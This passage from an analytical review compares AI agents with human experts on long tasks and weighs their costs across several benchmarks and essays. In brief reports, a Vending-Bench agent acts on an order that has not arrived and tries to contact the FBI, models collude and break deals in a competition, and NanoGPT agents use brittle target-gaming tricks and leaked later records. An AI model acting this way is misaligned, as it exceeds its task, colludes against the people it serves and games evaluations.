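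| 8 hours | One person, after eight hours | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
| 32 hours | Best of four people | Best of 16 | Best of 64 |

The two-to-one result shows that the best of four experts beat the best of many short agent runs. It does not measure how much a person improves between the ninth hour and the 32nd.

This method also makes people appear to gain more from extra time, because they start with fewer attempts. Suppose all scores follow a bell curve with the same spread for people and agents, so that only the number of attempts affects the gain. The best of four scores is then about 1.03 standard deviations above the average, the best of 16 about 1.77 and the best of 64 about 2.34. Going from eight hours to 32 takes people from one attempt to four, a gain of 1.03 standard deviations. An agent using two-hour runs goes from four attempts to 16 and gains 0.74, and one using half-hour runs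 goes from 16 to 64 and gains 0.58.

The rise between two and eight hours is better evidence, because the same people kept working throughout. They scored a quarter of what the agents did at two hours and slightly more than the agents at eight, even though the agents also improved as they got more attempts. Some of the people's rise was a delayed benefit from their initial reading, which happens only once per task.

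RE-Bench also favoured the agents because most of its seven tasks let them see their score and start again without consequences. Keeping the best of many runs depends on both conditions, and much real work offers neither. Parikh doubted that a lack of memory was holding the agents back. The scaffold saved long outputs to files, and the agents almost never opened them. He thought the main problem was planning far enough ahead and then carrying out the plan.

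### Later models on the same problems

Google has repeated the 32-hour test with newer models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) used five of the seven tasks, leaving out two that need internet access. The company made 24 two-hour runs per task, then repeatedly sampled 16 of them and kept the best score in each sample. One task hides the score from the agent, so the company used the average for that task instead.

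Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.04 and that Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27 in a mode that uses more test-time compute. On the fine-tuning task, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the program's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the designer's solution.

These scores are probably above the human result at 32 hours. Parikh recalled that the best agents of 2024 averaged about 0.6 with 64 hours, the longest budget. They are unlikely to have done better with 32 hours. People scored twice as high as the agents at 32 hours, so they averaged at most about 1.2. The comparison is rough because Google used fewer tasks and did not state a time budget for its February figures.

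A test at one time budget doesn't show that Gemini gains as much from extra time as the experts do, even if it has overtaken them. Splitting the time into two-hour runs also prevents the agent from building on work from earlier runs.

### A two-week contest and its reference line

In June 2026, researchers published a comparison of agents with people who had worked on one problem for up to two weeks. The researchers gave the agents the same problem, which came from AtCoder Heuristic Contest 014, a programming contest held in 2022. Contestants had to write a program that starts with marked dots on a grid and keeps adding dots that complete rectangles. Dots far from the centre are worth more, and no one knows the best possible score. Contestants could submit as often as they liked, and the leaderboard kept their best result. Coding agents weren't yet widely available, so the contestants worked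 without them.

The researchers ran Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 five times each, for 24 hours per run. An agent could see its scores and revise its program, and if it stopped early, the researchers resumed the same session. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens. The researchers compared the agents with the contest's top ten and top 50 finishers, tracking each person's best score over the two weeks.

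Raw scores are hard to compare on a problem like this, since the first improvements are easy and the last ones may take days. The researchers instead asked how often a longer effort beats a shorter one, and compared the answer with what repeated sampling would give. Suppose one side makes *k*_a independent attempts and the other makes *k*_b, all using the same method. If there are no ties, each attempt is equally likely to be the best of them all. The chance that the best one belongs to the first side is therefore its share of the attempts:

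P(a beats b) = *k*_a / (*k*_a + *k*_b)

The result doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed. It means that the odds of winning are *k*_a to *k*_b. In the Elo rating system, which comes from chess, a lead of *D* points means odds of 10^(*D*/400) to one. Setting the two equal gives:

*D* = 400 × log₁₀(*k*_a / *k*_b)

| Attempts compared with the other side | Chance of winning | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|
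| 2 times as many | 67% | 120 |
| 4 times as many | 80% | 241 |
| 10 times as many | 91% | 400 |
| 14 times as many | 93% | 458 |

Each doubling of the number of fresh attempts adds about 120 Elo points, whether from one to two or from 50 to 100. Repeated sampling therefore gives a straight line on a chart of Elo against the logarithm of effort. A contestant whose rating rises faster than this line is benefiting from earlier work, while one whose rating rises more slowly gains less from continuing than from making fresh attempts.

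Both agents improved quickly in the first few hours, but by the end of the day their ratings were rising more slowly than the line. The top contestants started more slowly but kept improving for days. Over that longer period, their ratings rose faster than the line, and they eventually passed the agents by a wide margin. The researchers concluded that people do more than sample, and that agents have a lot of room to improve.

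### Whether the contest shows that people learn and agents don't

The contest provides weaker evidence of human learning than the chart suggests, because the researchers chose people by their final results. In a large two-week contest where nobody learned and everyone made only independent attempts, each person's best attempt would be as likely to come in the first week as in the second. Of the ten people with the highest final scores, about five would have reached those scores by the end of the first week, and the other five would still have ordinary scores.

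A final score from this group beats one of the group's one-week scores about 75% of the time, because it nearly always beats the ordinary half of those scores and beats the other half about 50% of the time. The reference line predicts 67%. The group's rating therefore rises by 191 points in the second week instead of the predicted 120, which looks like learning even though nobody learned anything.

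A slow start has a similar effect. Someone who spends the first day preparing, then makes one attempt a day, has made one attempt by the end of day two and three by the end of day four. Doubling the time has tripled the number of attempts, which adds 191 points even if the attempts are independent. The chart also uses calendar time for people, which includes sleep and possibly other jobs, so a contestant who worked harder near the deadline would also rise above the line.

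People surely do learn over two weeks of programming, but these curves can't show how much of their late improvement came from learning.

The evidence that agents slow down is less open to this objection, because the researchers kept all five runs of each agent instead of picking the best. But the agents had one day and the people had 14. The line predicts that an agent that started again every day for two weeks and kept its best result would lead a single day's run by 458 points. The researchers' comparison does not account for this gain. Both models are also out of date, and one problem with five runs per agent is little evidence about long tasks in general.

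### What agents gain from their own experience

*EdgeBench*, published by ByteDance in July 2026, tested whether an agent's earlier work helps it later. On 17 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 got 12 hours, either as one continuous run or as six separate two-hour runs with everything wiped between them. The continuous run averaged 43.0 points out of 100, and the best of the six separate runs averaged 36.1. *Infrathon* also found that long runs usually did better for newer models. On RE-Bench in 2024, starting again had worked much better than continuing, but the claim that agents don't build on their earlier work no longer holds for the better agents.

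Some of the seven-point gain may come from not having to read the task and set everything up six times. But one run shows an agent using feedback in a way that independent attempts can't. The agent had to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves, and the scoring program gave separate scores for several parts of the result. Only 27 of the agent's 224 submissions raised its best score by at least a tenth of a point. After many general changes had failed, the separate scores showed that the largest error was in the motion of the two black holes. The agent concentrated on that and raised that part's score from 64 to 89 within an hour. Its best overall score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 during the run.

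### A curve that levels off

EdgeBench covers about 38,000 hours of agents' work on 134 tasks, including science, programming, formal mathematics and games. The main experiment gave five models three 12-hour runs on each task. Individual runs were irregular, with long flat stretches and sudden jumps, but the averages followed a smooth curve:

*S*(*t*) = *S*_max / (1 + (*t*_mid / *t*)^β)

Here *S*(*t*) is the average best score after *t* hours, *S*_max is the ceiling, *t*_mid is the time at which the average reaches half the ceiling, and β sets how steeply the average rises. The fit was nearly perfect, with an average R² of 0.998. A curve fitted to the first six and a half hours also predicted scores for the rest of the 12 hours to within about one point.

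| Time | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 39.0 | 36.8 | 29.7 |
| 4 hours | 45.7 | 42.1 | 34.0 |
| 8 hours | 49.8 | 46.3 | 38.0 |
| 12 hours | 51.3 | 48.4 | 39.3 |

For Opus 4.8, a ceiling of 55, a midpoint of 49 minutes and a β of 1 match the averages in the table to within about 0.2 points. With those values, each doubling of time roughly halves the distance to the ceiling. Another 12 hours would add about 1.7 points, and two weeks would bring the average to 54.9. The two-week figure is a long extrapolation, since EdgeBench's longest runs lasted 72 hours and covered only 18 tasks and two models. The ceiling is itself an estimate of what the agent could reach under the tested conditions.

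If that extrapolation is right, the sceptic is right that extra time soon stops paying for this model. But a curve that levels off doesn't mean that the agent has stopped learning. ByteDance's explanation treats a task as a network of parts, where finishing one part makes the parts connected to it easier. If *x* is the share of the attainable score that the agent has already earned, then:

d*x* / d(log *t*) = β*x*(1 − *x*)

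Under this theory, progress is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, fastest halfway through the run, and slow again at the end because little remains that it can still improve. An agent can therefore learn throughout the run and still level off.

The data don't show that the theory is correct, because three other S-shaped curves fit almost as well, with typical errors of 0.40 points compared with 0.39 for the theory's curve. A straight line in the logarithm of time fit clearly worse, with a typical error of 0.72 points. Repeated sampling on tasks of varied difficulty can also produce an S-shape, so the restart experiment is much better evidence of learning than the quality of the fit.

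A larger context window raised scores but had little effect on how progress slowed over time. On 42 tasks, Opus 4.8 with a context window of one million tokens led the same model with 200,000 tokens by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 points after 12. If a shortage of context had slowed progress, the lead should have grown during the run.

Newer models also improved faster. ByteDance chose 18 tasks on which models started with similar scores and measured how much each model's score rose in two hours. This gain grew about eightfold from GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Across leading models, it doubled roughly every three months. A larger share of the newer models' submissions beat their previous best score, so the increase didn't come only from submitting more often. However, a two-hour test measures early progress, so it doesn't resolve the doubts from the contest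 about how long agents keep improving.

All of these curves describe agents. ByteDance recorded an average of 57 hours of expert effort per task, but a total doesn't show how quickly a person's work improves or when it levels off.

### Experiments with hidden rules

In some tasks, the solver has only experiments to work from. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built three small worlds with hidden rules for *UltraHorizon*. In one, the agent moves around a grid of letters and must work out what each letter does. For example, one letter adds two points if the number of steps so far is divisible by three and subtracts one otherwise. The other two involve changing strings of letters and breeding an alien organism with three sets of genes.

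The researchers tested five models available in 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and all scored below the human participants. More steps didn't reliably help. On the grid, GLM-4.5's score peaked at 7.3 out of 100 with 125 steps and fell to 6.6 with 150. In the genetics world, it did best with the smallest budget, 25 steps.

The drop on the grid is too small to mean much. Each correct rule was worth 20 points and each average came from 32 runs, so the difference is about one correct rule across all the runs. The very low scores at every budget are stronger evidence against the model.

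The scaffold may also explain why extra steps didn't help. It kept at most 200 messages and deleted the oldest first. With the largest budgets, GLM-4.5 made an average of 252 tool calls on the grid and 352 in the genetics world, so it lost the record of its first experiments unless it had taken notes. Luo and colleagues got better results by clearing the history when it was nearly full and telling the agent to reread its notes.

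Agents often stopped too soon as well. When the researchers stopped requiring 50 experiments in the world of letter strings and let each agent decide when to finish, all five models cut their tool calls by about two thirds or more.

Early stopping also complicates the test meant to show that length was the main problem. GLM-4.5 scored 34% of the available points with one hidden rule on the grid and 6% with five. Luo and colleagues conclude that the agent struggled more with sustaining a long investigation than with working out individual rules. But although it could explore as long as it liked, its tool calls rose only from 46 to 88, or from 46 to 18 per rule. It also missed the single rule about two times in three, which suggests that the reasoning was hard even in the short version.

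### Simple work that goes on for months

RE-Bench and the programming contest both used hard problems, where people may do better in the later hours because they have better ideas. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether the human advantage also appears when every step is easy. Agents ran a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying $2 a day in fees. They had to email suppliers, restock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. A run ended after 2,000 messages and typically used about 25 million tokens.

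One person did the same job for five hours and finished with $844. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs, and OpenAI's o3-mini averaged $907. The person got through 67 simulated days, while Claude's runs lasted about 124 days on average. Claude also made more per simulated day, roughly $14 compared with the person's $5.

Claude was much less reliable than those averages suggest. Its worst run sold nothing and ended with $476. In its shortest run, it treated an order as delivered before it had arrived, couldn't stock the machine and announced that it was closing the business. When the daily fee continued, it tried to contact the FBI. Every model had at least one run that went wrong, and agents rarely recovered. Backlund and Petersson found no clear connection between these failures and the moment the context filled up.

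The person beat the worst run of every model, but Vending-Bench included only one human attempt, so it can't show how often people would fail or how much they would gain from a longer run. It does show that people don't always outperform models on long tasks, even the models available in early 2025, and that inconsistency can be a bigger problem for an agent than its average performance.

The second version lasts a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund requests. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate from Andon Labs, which created the test, that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. In a version where agents compete with each other, Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance at $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That is less than a fifth of the estimate,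 but competition holds down prices and sales, and the $63,000 was calculated rather than earned by a person running the machine for a year.

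## What long tasks cost beside human labour

An hour of an agent's work rarely costs the same as an hour of a person's, so tests that give both equal time don't show which is better value. If agents reach longer time horizons only because the cost of running them grows even faster, they could become able to do month-long jobs, but at a price nobody would pay.

### Ord's hourly cost

Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* raised this possibility in December 2025. By Ord's figures, models had grown about 4,000-fold in seven years, and the tokens they generated per task about 100,000-fold. Efficiency gains had offset some of this growth, but METR's chart of horizons can't show how much because it leaves out cost.

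Ord defines a model's *hourly cost* as the cost of a task at its 50% time horizon, divided by the hours a human would need for the task. If a model's horizon is two hours and a task of that length costs $20 to run, its hourly cost is $10, however quickly the model works. If horizons triple every year and the cost of a task at the horizon also triples, the hourly cost stays the same. If the cost of the task grows fivefold instead, the hourly cost rises by two thirds every year, and each new model competes less well with people on cost.

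METR runs each model until its performance stops improving, and sometimes far beyond that, so the total cost can greatly exceed what the result required. Ord instead used a chart from METR's GPT-5 results, which plots the horizon each model reaches against its spending limit per task. On each curve, Ord marked a *sweet spot*, where the hourly cost is lowest, and a *saturation point*, where 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

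| | Hourly cost at a smaller budget | Hourly cost near the longest horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 (sweet spot) | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $13 (45-minute tasks) | $120 (2-hour tasks) |
| o3 | $40 (sweet spot) | $350 (1.5-hour tasks) |
| Human software engineer | about $120 | about $120 |

Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs at both points marked on the chart. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and expects practical use of agents to fall further and further behind METR's trend. But the chart covered few models, and METR had estimated the prices for o3 and GPT-5 from those of o1, an expensive older model. Ord is puzzled by how costly OpenAI's models looked and warns against relying on the comparison with human wages.

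An earlier essay, Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), gives one reason to expect rising bills. Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained to reason at length, with an older Claude model that Ord assumed was its starting point. Ord fitted a line to the newer model's scores at different token counts and measured how far the older model's score fell below that line. This gap is the gain from training at equal token use, and the rest of the improvement came with longer answers.

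| Benchmark | Gain at equal tokens (points) | Further gain with more tokens (points) | Share from more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (contest mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the newer model's reasoning ran up to 30 times as long, and users pay for the extra length on every question. But training also taught the newer model to use long reasoning, so the second column doesn't show what the older model would have gained from a larger budget. The comparison covers only one pair of models on short questions.

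Long agent runs cost extra because the agent rereads the whole record before each action. Smith (2026), in *DigDig*, describes research in which this was the main reason agentic coding used about 1,000 times as many tokens as chatting about code. If every action adds 1,000 tokens to the record, the model reads about five million tokens over 100 actions and about 20 million over 200, so doubling the length of the run quadruples the reading. Bills needn't rise that steeply, because sellers charge much less for text that the model has recently processed, and a scaffold that summarises old work limits how much the agent rereads.

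### Cost as a share of the human bill

In a Redwood Research essay responding to Ord, Ryan Greenblatt distinguishes diminishing returns from the ordinary cost of bigger jobs, for which people also charge more. If an agent costs $2 for a one-hour task and $16 for an eight-hour one, it costs under 2% of what a $120-an-hour engineer would in both cases. Greenblatt therefore proposes tracking the agent's cost as a share of the human cost.

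If a new model completes longer tasks at the same share of the human cost, developers can repeat that gain without making agents less competitive. If the share rises from 2% to 50%, another such increase would make the agent cost more than the person. Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 was repeatable, with the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad as a likely exception. The essay's curves use invented data, so they illustrate the distinction but don't test it.

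Ord's hourly cost already adjusts for task size because, at a fixed wage, dividing by human hours is equivalent to dividing by the human wage bill. The two therefore agree on what to measure but disagree about whether it is rising. To settle this, researchers would need the actual cost of every run, including failed ones, for successive models working near their horizons with the same scaffold.

*AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting ...*, a 2026 analysis on Redwood Research's blog, estimates costs from METR's published runs, which are the best available data. For each model, it takes the tasks the model completed that were between 0.79 and 1.29 times as long as the model's 50% horizon, and calculates the median ratio of token cost to human cost. The ratio was roughly 3% for current frontier models, and it did not trend upward as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

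The author also calculated how fast horizons would have grown if a success counted only when it cost less than a set share of the human cost. The horizon has doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months since 2024, whether there is no cap or a cap anywhere from a quarter of the human cost down to one thirty-second. The tightest caps excluded some models, but enough newer ones met them that the trend barely changed.

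These results differ so much from Ord's because of how he calculated cost. A model's fitted horizon reaches its maximum only when the budget covers the most expensive successes, which are often on tasks much longer than the horizon. For GPT-5, Ord's method in effect divides the price of a four-hour task by a horizon of 1.6 hours. GPT-5's median successful run on tasks of one to two hours cost $1.29, but Ord's method requires a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range. The author found that, across models, Ord's method overstated the median hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64.

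This is a strong objection to Ord's dollar figures, and an error that varies this much also makes his trend unreliable. But a median over successful runs leaves out the cost of failures, which a buyer also pays for, and agents may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of a given length. Including failures raised the ratios for o1-preview, o1 and o3, which spent heavily on tasks they never finished, but made little difference for most other models.

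Suppose an agent succeeds half the time, and a successful attempt costs 3% of what a person would charge for the task, while a failed one costs 30%. There is one failure per success on average, so each success costs 33% of the human price. Now suppose every attempt costs 3%, but a person has to check each one, which takes a tenth of the time they would need to do the task. The two attempts needed on average then cost 6% in tokens and 20% in checking. Both examples assume that a retry is as likely to work as a first try, which is often false for agents. When work can't be checked automatically, paying a person to check it could easily cost more than running the agent.

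A commenter on Redwood Research's essay made a related objection. Engineers often spend much of a task working out what the task is, and an agent that lacks their knowledge of the product and its users may explore far more wrong approaches. Its costs could then grow faster than task length, even if they don't on METR's tasks, which are well specified and so can't be used to test this.

Ord is right that the hourly cost rises when a user gives a single model a larger budget. AISI's cyber tests imply an elasticity of 0.65, at which doubling a model's horizon takes 2.9 times the tokens and so raises the hourly cost by about 45%. The METR data show no such rise from one model to the next, at least up to early 2026.

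### A budget at which people pull ahead

Both sides of that dispute measure cost on tasks that an agent either passes or fails. Many long jobs have no finish line, and each further dollar buys a slightly better result. For these, METR proposed the *expenditure horizon* in July 2026. It is the budget at which an agent and a person, given equal money, improve the result by the same amount. In a review of such measures, METR (2026) defines it as

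*X* = the largest *x* at which *s*_A(*x*) ≥ *s*_H(*x*)

where *s*_A(*x*) and *s*_H(*x*) are the scores that the agent and the person reach after spending *x*. The definition assumes that agents lead at small budgets and people at large ones, as on RE-Bench. If agents led at every budget, the curves would never cross and the measure would have no finite value. If the two curves had similar slopes, a small error in either could move the crossing point a long way.

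The same curves also give the largest *saving*, meaning the most that a buyer can save by using the agent to reach some score instead of paying people to reach it:

saving = the maximum over *x* of *s*_H⁻¹(*s*_A(*x*)) − *x*

Here *s*_H⁻¹ gives the amount people would charge to reach a given score. To see how the two measures differ, suppose *x* dollars of human labour speed up a program by *x*/2500 per cent, and *x* dollars spent on an agent speed it up by √(*x*/625) per cent.

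| Budget | People | Agent | Human price of the agent's result | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $625 | 0.25% | 1% | $2,500 | $1,875 |
| $2,500 | 1% | 2% | $5,000 | $2,500 |
| $5,625 | 2.25% | 3% | $7,500 | $1,875 |
| $10,000 | 4% | 4% | $10,000 | $0 |
| $40,000 | 16% | 8% | $20,000 | −$20,000 |

The curves cross at $10,000 and 4%, so the expenditure horizon is $10,000. But a buyer who can use both should stop paying the agent at $2,500, where the next dollar buys the same improvement from either. By then the agent has produced a 2% improvement that would have cost $5,000 in human labour. If the gains can be added together, a buyer with $10,000 can get 2% from the agent for $2,500 and 3% from people for $7,500, for a total of 5%, compared with 4% from spending everything on either one. The expenditure horizon is therefore a poor guide to how much to spend on an agent. METR acknowledges this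 but prefers the measure because it is easier to explain and estimate.

### The NanoGPT trial

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight H100 graphics processors. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 38 contributors set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. Some of their ideas have spread beyond the contest. For example, developers of much larger models adopted the Muon optimiser, which sets how a model's parameters change during training.

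To estimate the cost of the human work, METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records. These took 142 hours and cut the training time by a total of 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the hours behind every record from its code and discussion. The model's estimates were too low for the six records, so METR scaled all its estimates up by 58%. This gave about 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500. The hours needed per 1% stayed surprisingly steady as the training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half.

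The human labour probably cost more than METR estimated. The estimate leaves out the research behind borrowed ideas and most of the time contributors spent thinking and talking between records. One of the two contributors put that time at about 500 hours over the year, though METR mentions only several days in its summary of the interviews. Spread over that contributor's 18 records, 500 hours would add about 28 hours to each, more than the 24 hours METR counted on average for the six records.

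Six models then worked alone for five days, starting from record 78, which was set in March 2026. Each had 32 processors and up to $10,000 to cover both tokens and experiments. METR reran every apparent improvement at least 40 times because training times vary by chance.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found only noise. The other four models had expenditure horizons of $600 to $3,300. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, sped up training by about 1% and about 1.5%. At the wage METR uses, $3,300 buys 22 hours of a person's time. All the human work on the speedrun cost an estimated $250,000.

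The horizons depend heavily on the assumed price of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Dividing each horizon by the human price in the same row gives the agent's speedup at that point. GPT-5.5's speedup was 0.92% at $2,300 and 0.94% at $9,400, so the extra $7,100 added almost nothing. Claude Opus 4.8's rose from 1.32% to 1.44%, but its last horizon lies beyond the $10,000 limit and so apparently rests on the assumption that the speedup stayed at its level at the end of the run. Both agents had nearly stopped improving after two or three thousand dollars, and that finding doesn't depend on the uncertain price of human work.

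The contest's maintainer judged that about 70% of the two best agents' ideas were worth merging, but these accounted for only about 60% of Claude's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. People would have charged roughly $2,250 for the useful part of Claude's work and $1,250 for GPT-5.5's. The maintainer called GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data the "coolest one". Most of the other changes adjusted settings, and some were brittle tricks, such as freezing part of the model just before it reached the target.

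Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its scaffold encouraged waste by giving the agents constant access to so many processors. Cheaper experiments would have brought the same gains sooner, but METR doubts they would have raised the final speedup or changed the horizon much. The cost of human labour excludes computing, but this hardly affects the comparison, since each of the two contributors had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records.

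Starting from record 78 may have made the agents look worse, because that record already included improvements found by AI systems, and these had probably used up some of the ideas that agents could find. METR could not simply start from a much older record, because in earlier trials from record 12, Claude Opus 4.7 explicitly applied later improvements from its training data. When METR asked the models about records after number 78, none showed any knowledge of them.

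Other agents have set records in the contest. In an April 2026 note, METR counted four records that credit an AI system alongside a person. All four were real improvements of shallow or moderate depth, and recent human records looked similar. One system found that compiled code was ignoring a setting, which had gone unnoticed for months. Nobody had disclosed how much the AI systems cost to run or how much people had guided them.

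The trial also did not test people and agents working together, which is how most researchers use these models. METR expects a well-run combination to beat either alone, though one of its earlier experiments found that people sometimes did worse with AI help. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric ...* points out that the trial did not include the newer Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5. The results show where mid-2026 agents stopped on one heavily optimised problem, and a stronger model might stop much later.

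### Cheap or impossible

Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR and one of the measure's creators, has a theory of why agents start well and then stall. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all of them. An agent can reach only a share λ, but picks those more cheaply. After spending *x*_H on people and *x*_A on agents, the share of apples left is

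λ × e^(−*r*_H *x*_H − *r*_A *x*_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−*r*_H *x*_H)

where *r*_H and *r*_A are the rates at which people and agents find apples per dollar. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can. A buyer should pay for the agent first and switch to people when the agent has used up

(1 / *r*_A) × ln[λ(*r*_A − *r*_H) / ((1 − λ) *r*_H)]

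Suppose the agent can reach 30% of the apples and finds those at a rate of 0.1 per $1,000, ten times the human rate of 0.01. The buyer should then switch to people after spending $13,500, when the agent has picked 22% of all the apples. People would have needed about $25,000 to pick as many. Spending another $13,500 on the agent would add less than 6%, because few apples remain within its reach. So a buyer can't get two weeks' worth of human progress by running a one-week agent twice. A new model with a longer reach would make it worth starting with an agent again and switching to people later.

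Cunningham (2026) makes a bolder claim in *Expenditure on Agents*, that agents can broadly either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all. A weaker version holds only that agents have a lower elasticity than people at every budget. Cunningham considers this version more useful because researchers can test it without spending enormous sums.

The weaker version is enough to show why spending on agents is a poor guide to their value. Let *V*(*E*) be the dollar value of what a buyer gets by spending *E*. At the best budget, another dollar returns exactly one dollar of value, so d*V*/d*E* = 1. Elasticity is (d*V*/d*E*) × (*E*/*V*), so at that budget it equals *E*/*V*, which is spending as a share of value. In the invented NanoGPT example, the agent's elasticity is 0.5, and the buyer spends $2,500 on work worth $5,000. With an elasticity of 0.1, the same $2,500 would have bought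 $25,000 of value. A company could therefore depend heavily on agents while spending little on them.

Cunningham and Shetty support the theory with cases where agents made real but limited advances. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch agent tried about 700 changes to a small training program over two days and kept about 20, which together cut the training time by about 11%. AlphaEvolve, Google's coding agent, sped up an important part of the training code for Gemini by 23%. On AlgoTune, a benchmark of program speed, an agent made the code for one task 142 times faster, mainly by replacing plain Python with calls to a standard library. The mathematician Terence Tao described AI systems as clearing the easiest of Paul Erdős's open problems, with about 50 solved and 600 left.

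Agents found cheap improvements in these cases, but the cases are weaker evidence on whether agents could have found harder ones for more money, because they include no comparable record of spending well beyond the human cost. Estimates of what agents can contribute are also imprecise. Cunningham and Shetty put it at about a week of professional work as of March 2026 in one place, and at about a month in another. A later measurement with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8's 22 hours on NanoGPT, is lower than both.

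eWeek's *AI Agents vs Human Workers* offers some broader support, reporting a study in which agents cost 90% to 96% less than people but succeeded less often on every type of task. If current models typically complete tasks near their horizons for 3% of the human cost, most of their successes cost far less than human labour would.

The strong claim has exceptions, however. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when its o3 model attempted ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles designed to be easy for people. Greenblatt expects many easily checked jobs to have a long middle range in which eight times the computation doubles the horizon. Each doubling would then quadruple the agent's cost as a share of the human cost. An agent that started at 3% would reach 12%, then 48%, then 192%, so it could do some tasks only at nearly twice the human price. Even in the NanoGPT trial, Claude's last 0.12 points came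 somewhere after the first $3,300, and people would have charged about $300 for them, though a gain that small could be noise. The strong claim seems to describe most current tasks fairly well, but it fails where an agent can check its answers easily and keep trying.

### Falling prices and rising bills

A task that costs too much today may soon be affordable. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined benchmark results with token prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of five to ten a year, while the cost of running whichever model had the highest score rose by a factor of three to 18 a year.

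The cost of reaching a given score can fall while the cost of setting a new record rises, because a higher score needs more computation. In the researchers' illustration, the price of computation falls tenfold, but a slightly better score requires 100 times as much computation. Reaching the old record score then costs a tenth of what it did, while the new record costs ten times what the old one did when it was set.

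The researchers traced the falling prices to several causes. They used models that anyone may download and run, where competition keeps profit margins low, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. Prices still fell roughly threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms. Prices fell much faster for strong performance than for weak. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of scores in the highest band fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of scores in the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold.

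Epoch AI's estimates vary more, with prices at fixed performance falling between nine-fold and 900-fold a year depending on the task, according to IMD's *AI keeps getting cheaper, your bill keeps going up*. Gundlach and colleagues got lower figures partly because they priced the whole benchmark run rather than each token, and newer models use more tokens per answer.

Higher spending accounts for part of the progress in scores. When Gundlach and colleagues held the price of a run constant, improvement slowed by about half on GPQA Diamond, about 15% on contest mathematics and about 19% on software repairs, though the last figure comes from only 13 data points. Greenblatt's reply doesn't apply to these results, because the questions stayed the same length while the best answers became more expensive. Ord's concern therefore has better support on fixed sets of questions than on METR's increasingly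 long tasks.

Falling prices limit how much the concern matters. Ord's most expensive example was o3, at $350 an hour compared with $120 for a person. If the price of that performance falls by a factor of five to ten a year, the agent matches the human price within six to eight months. That delay would grow only if each new model arrived at a higher multiple of the human cost than the last, and METR's runs show no sign of that. But Gundlach and colleagues' best data come from short questions, and their estimate for software repairs is so uncertain that it is consistent with no fall in price. Nobody has measured how fast the price of a fixed day-long or week-long task is falling.

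## Whether money spent on better models keeps paying

A user can wait for a better model instead of spending more on today's, but a developer has to pay to train it first. The sceptic's third statement is that agents will stay weak on long tasks however much developers spend on better models. For the same models, the returns on training shrink quickly by one measure and hold steady by another.

### One curve on two scales

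Developers build a language model in two main stages. In the first, *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Its *loss* measures how badly it predicts. If the model gave a probability of *q* to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln *q*, and researchers average this over many tokens. Some loss always remains, because nobody could predict every word a person writes. The rest falls as a power of training compute, a regularity that researchers call a *scaling law*:

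*L* = *A* × *C*^(−α)

Here *C* is the training compute, and *A* and α are constants fitted to measurements. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) calculate from a standard set of measurements that halving this part of the loss takes about 90 times as much compute. That corresponds to an α of about 0.15. Halving it again takes another factor of 90, or about 8,100 times the original compute.

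To relate loss to success on tasks, they assume that an answer has *T* tokens, that every token must be right, and that errors are independent. The chance of success is then e^(−*LT*), where *L* is the loss per token. When errors are rare, the error rate is about *L* × *T*, so halving the loss halves the error rate. By the earlier formula for compounding errors, that doubles the number of steps an agent can complete with a 50% chance of success. The table starts from an invented error rate of 1%.

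| Training compute | Error per step | Success on a 10-step task | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 90.4% | 69 |
| 90 | 0.5% | 95.1% | 138 |
| 8,100 | 0.25% | 97.5% | 277 |
| 729,000 | 0.125% | 98.8% | 554 |

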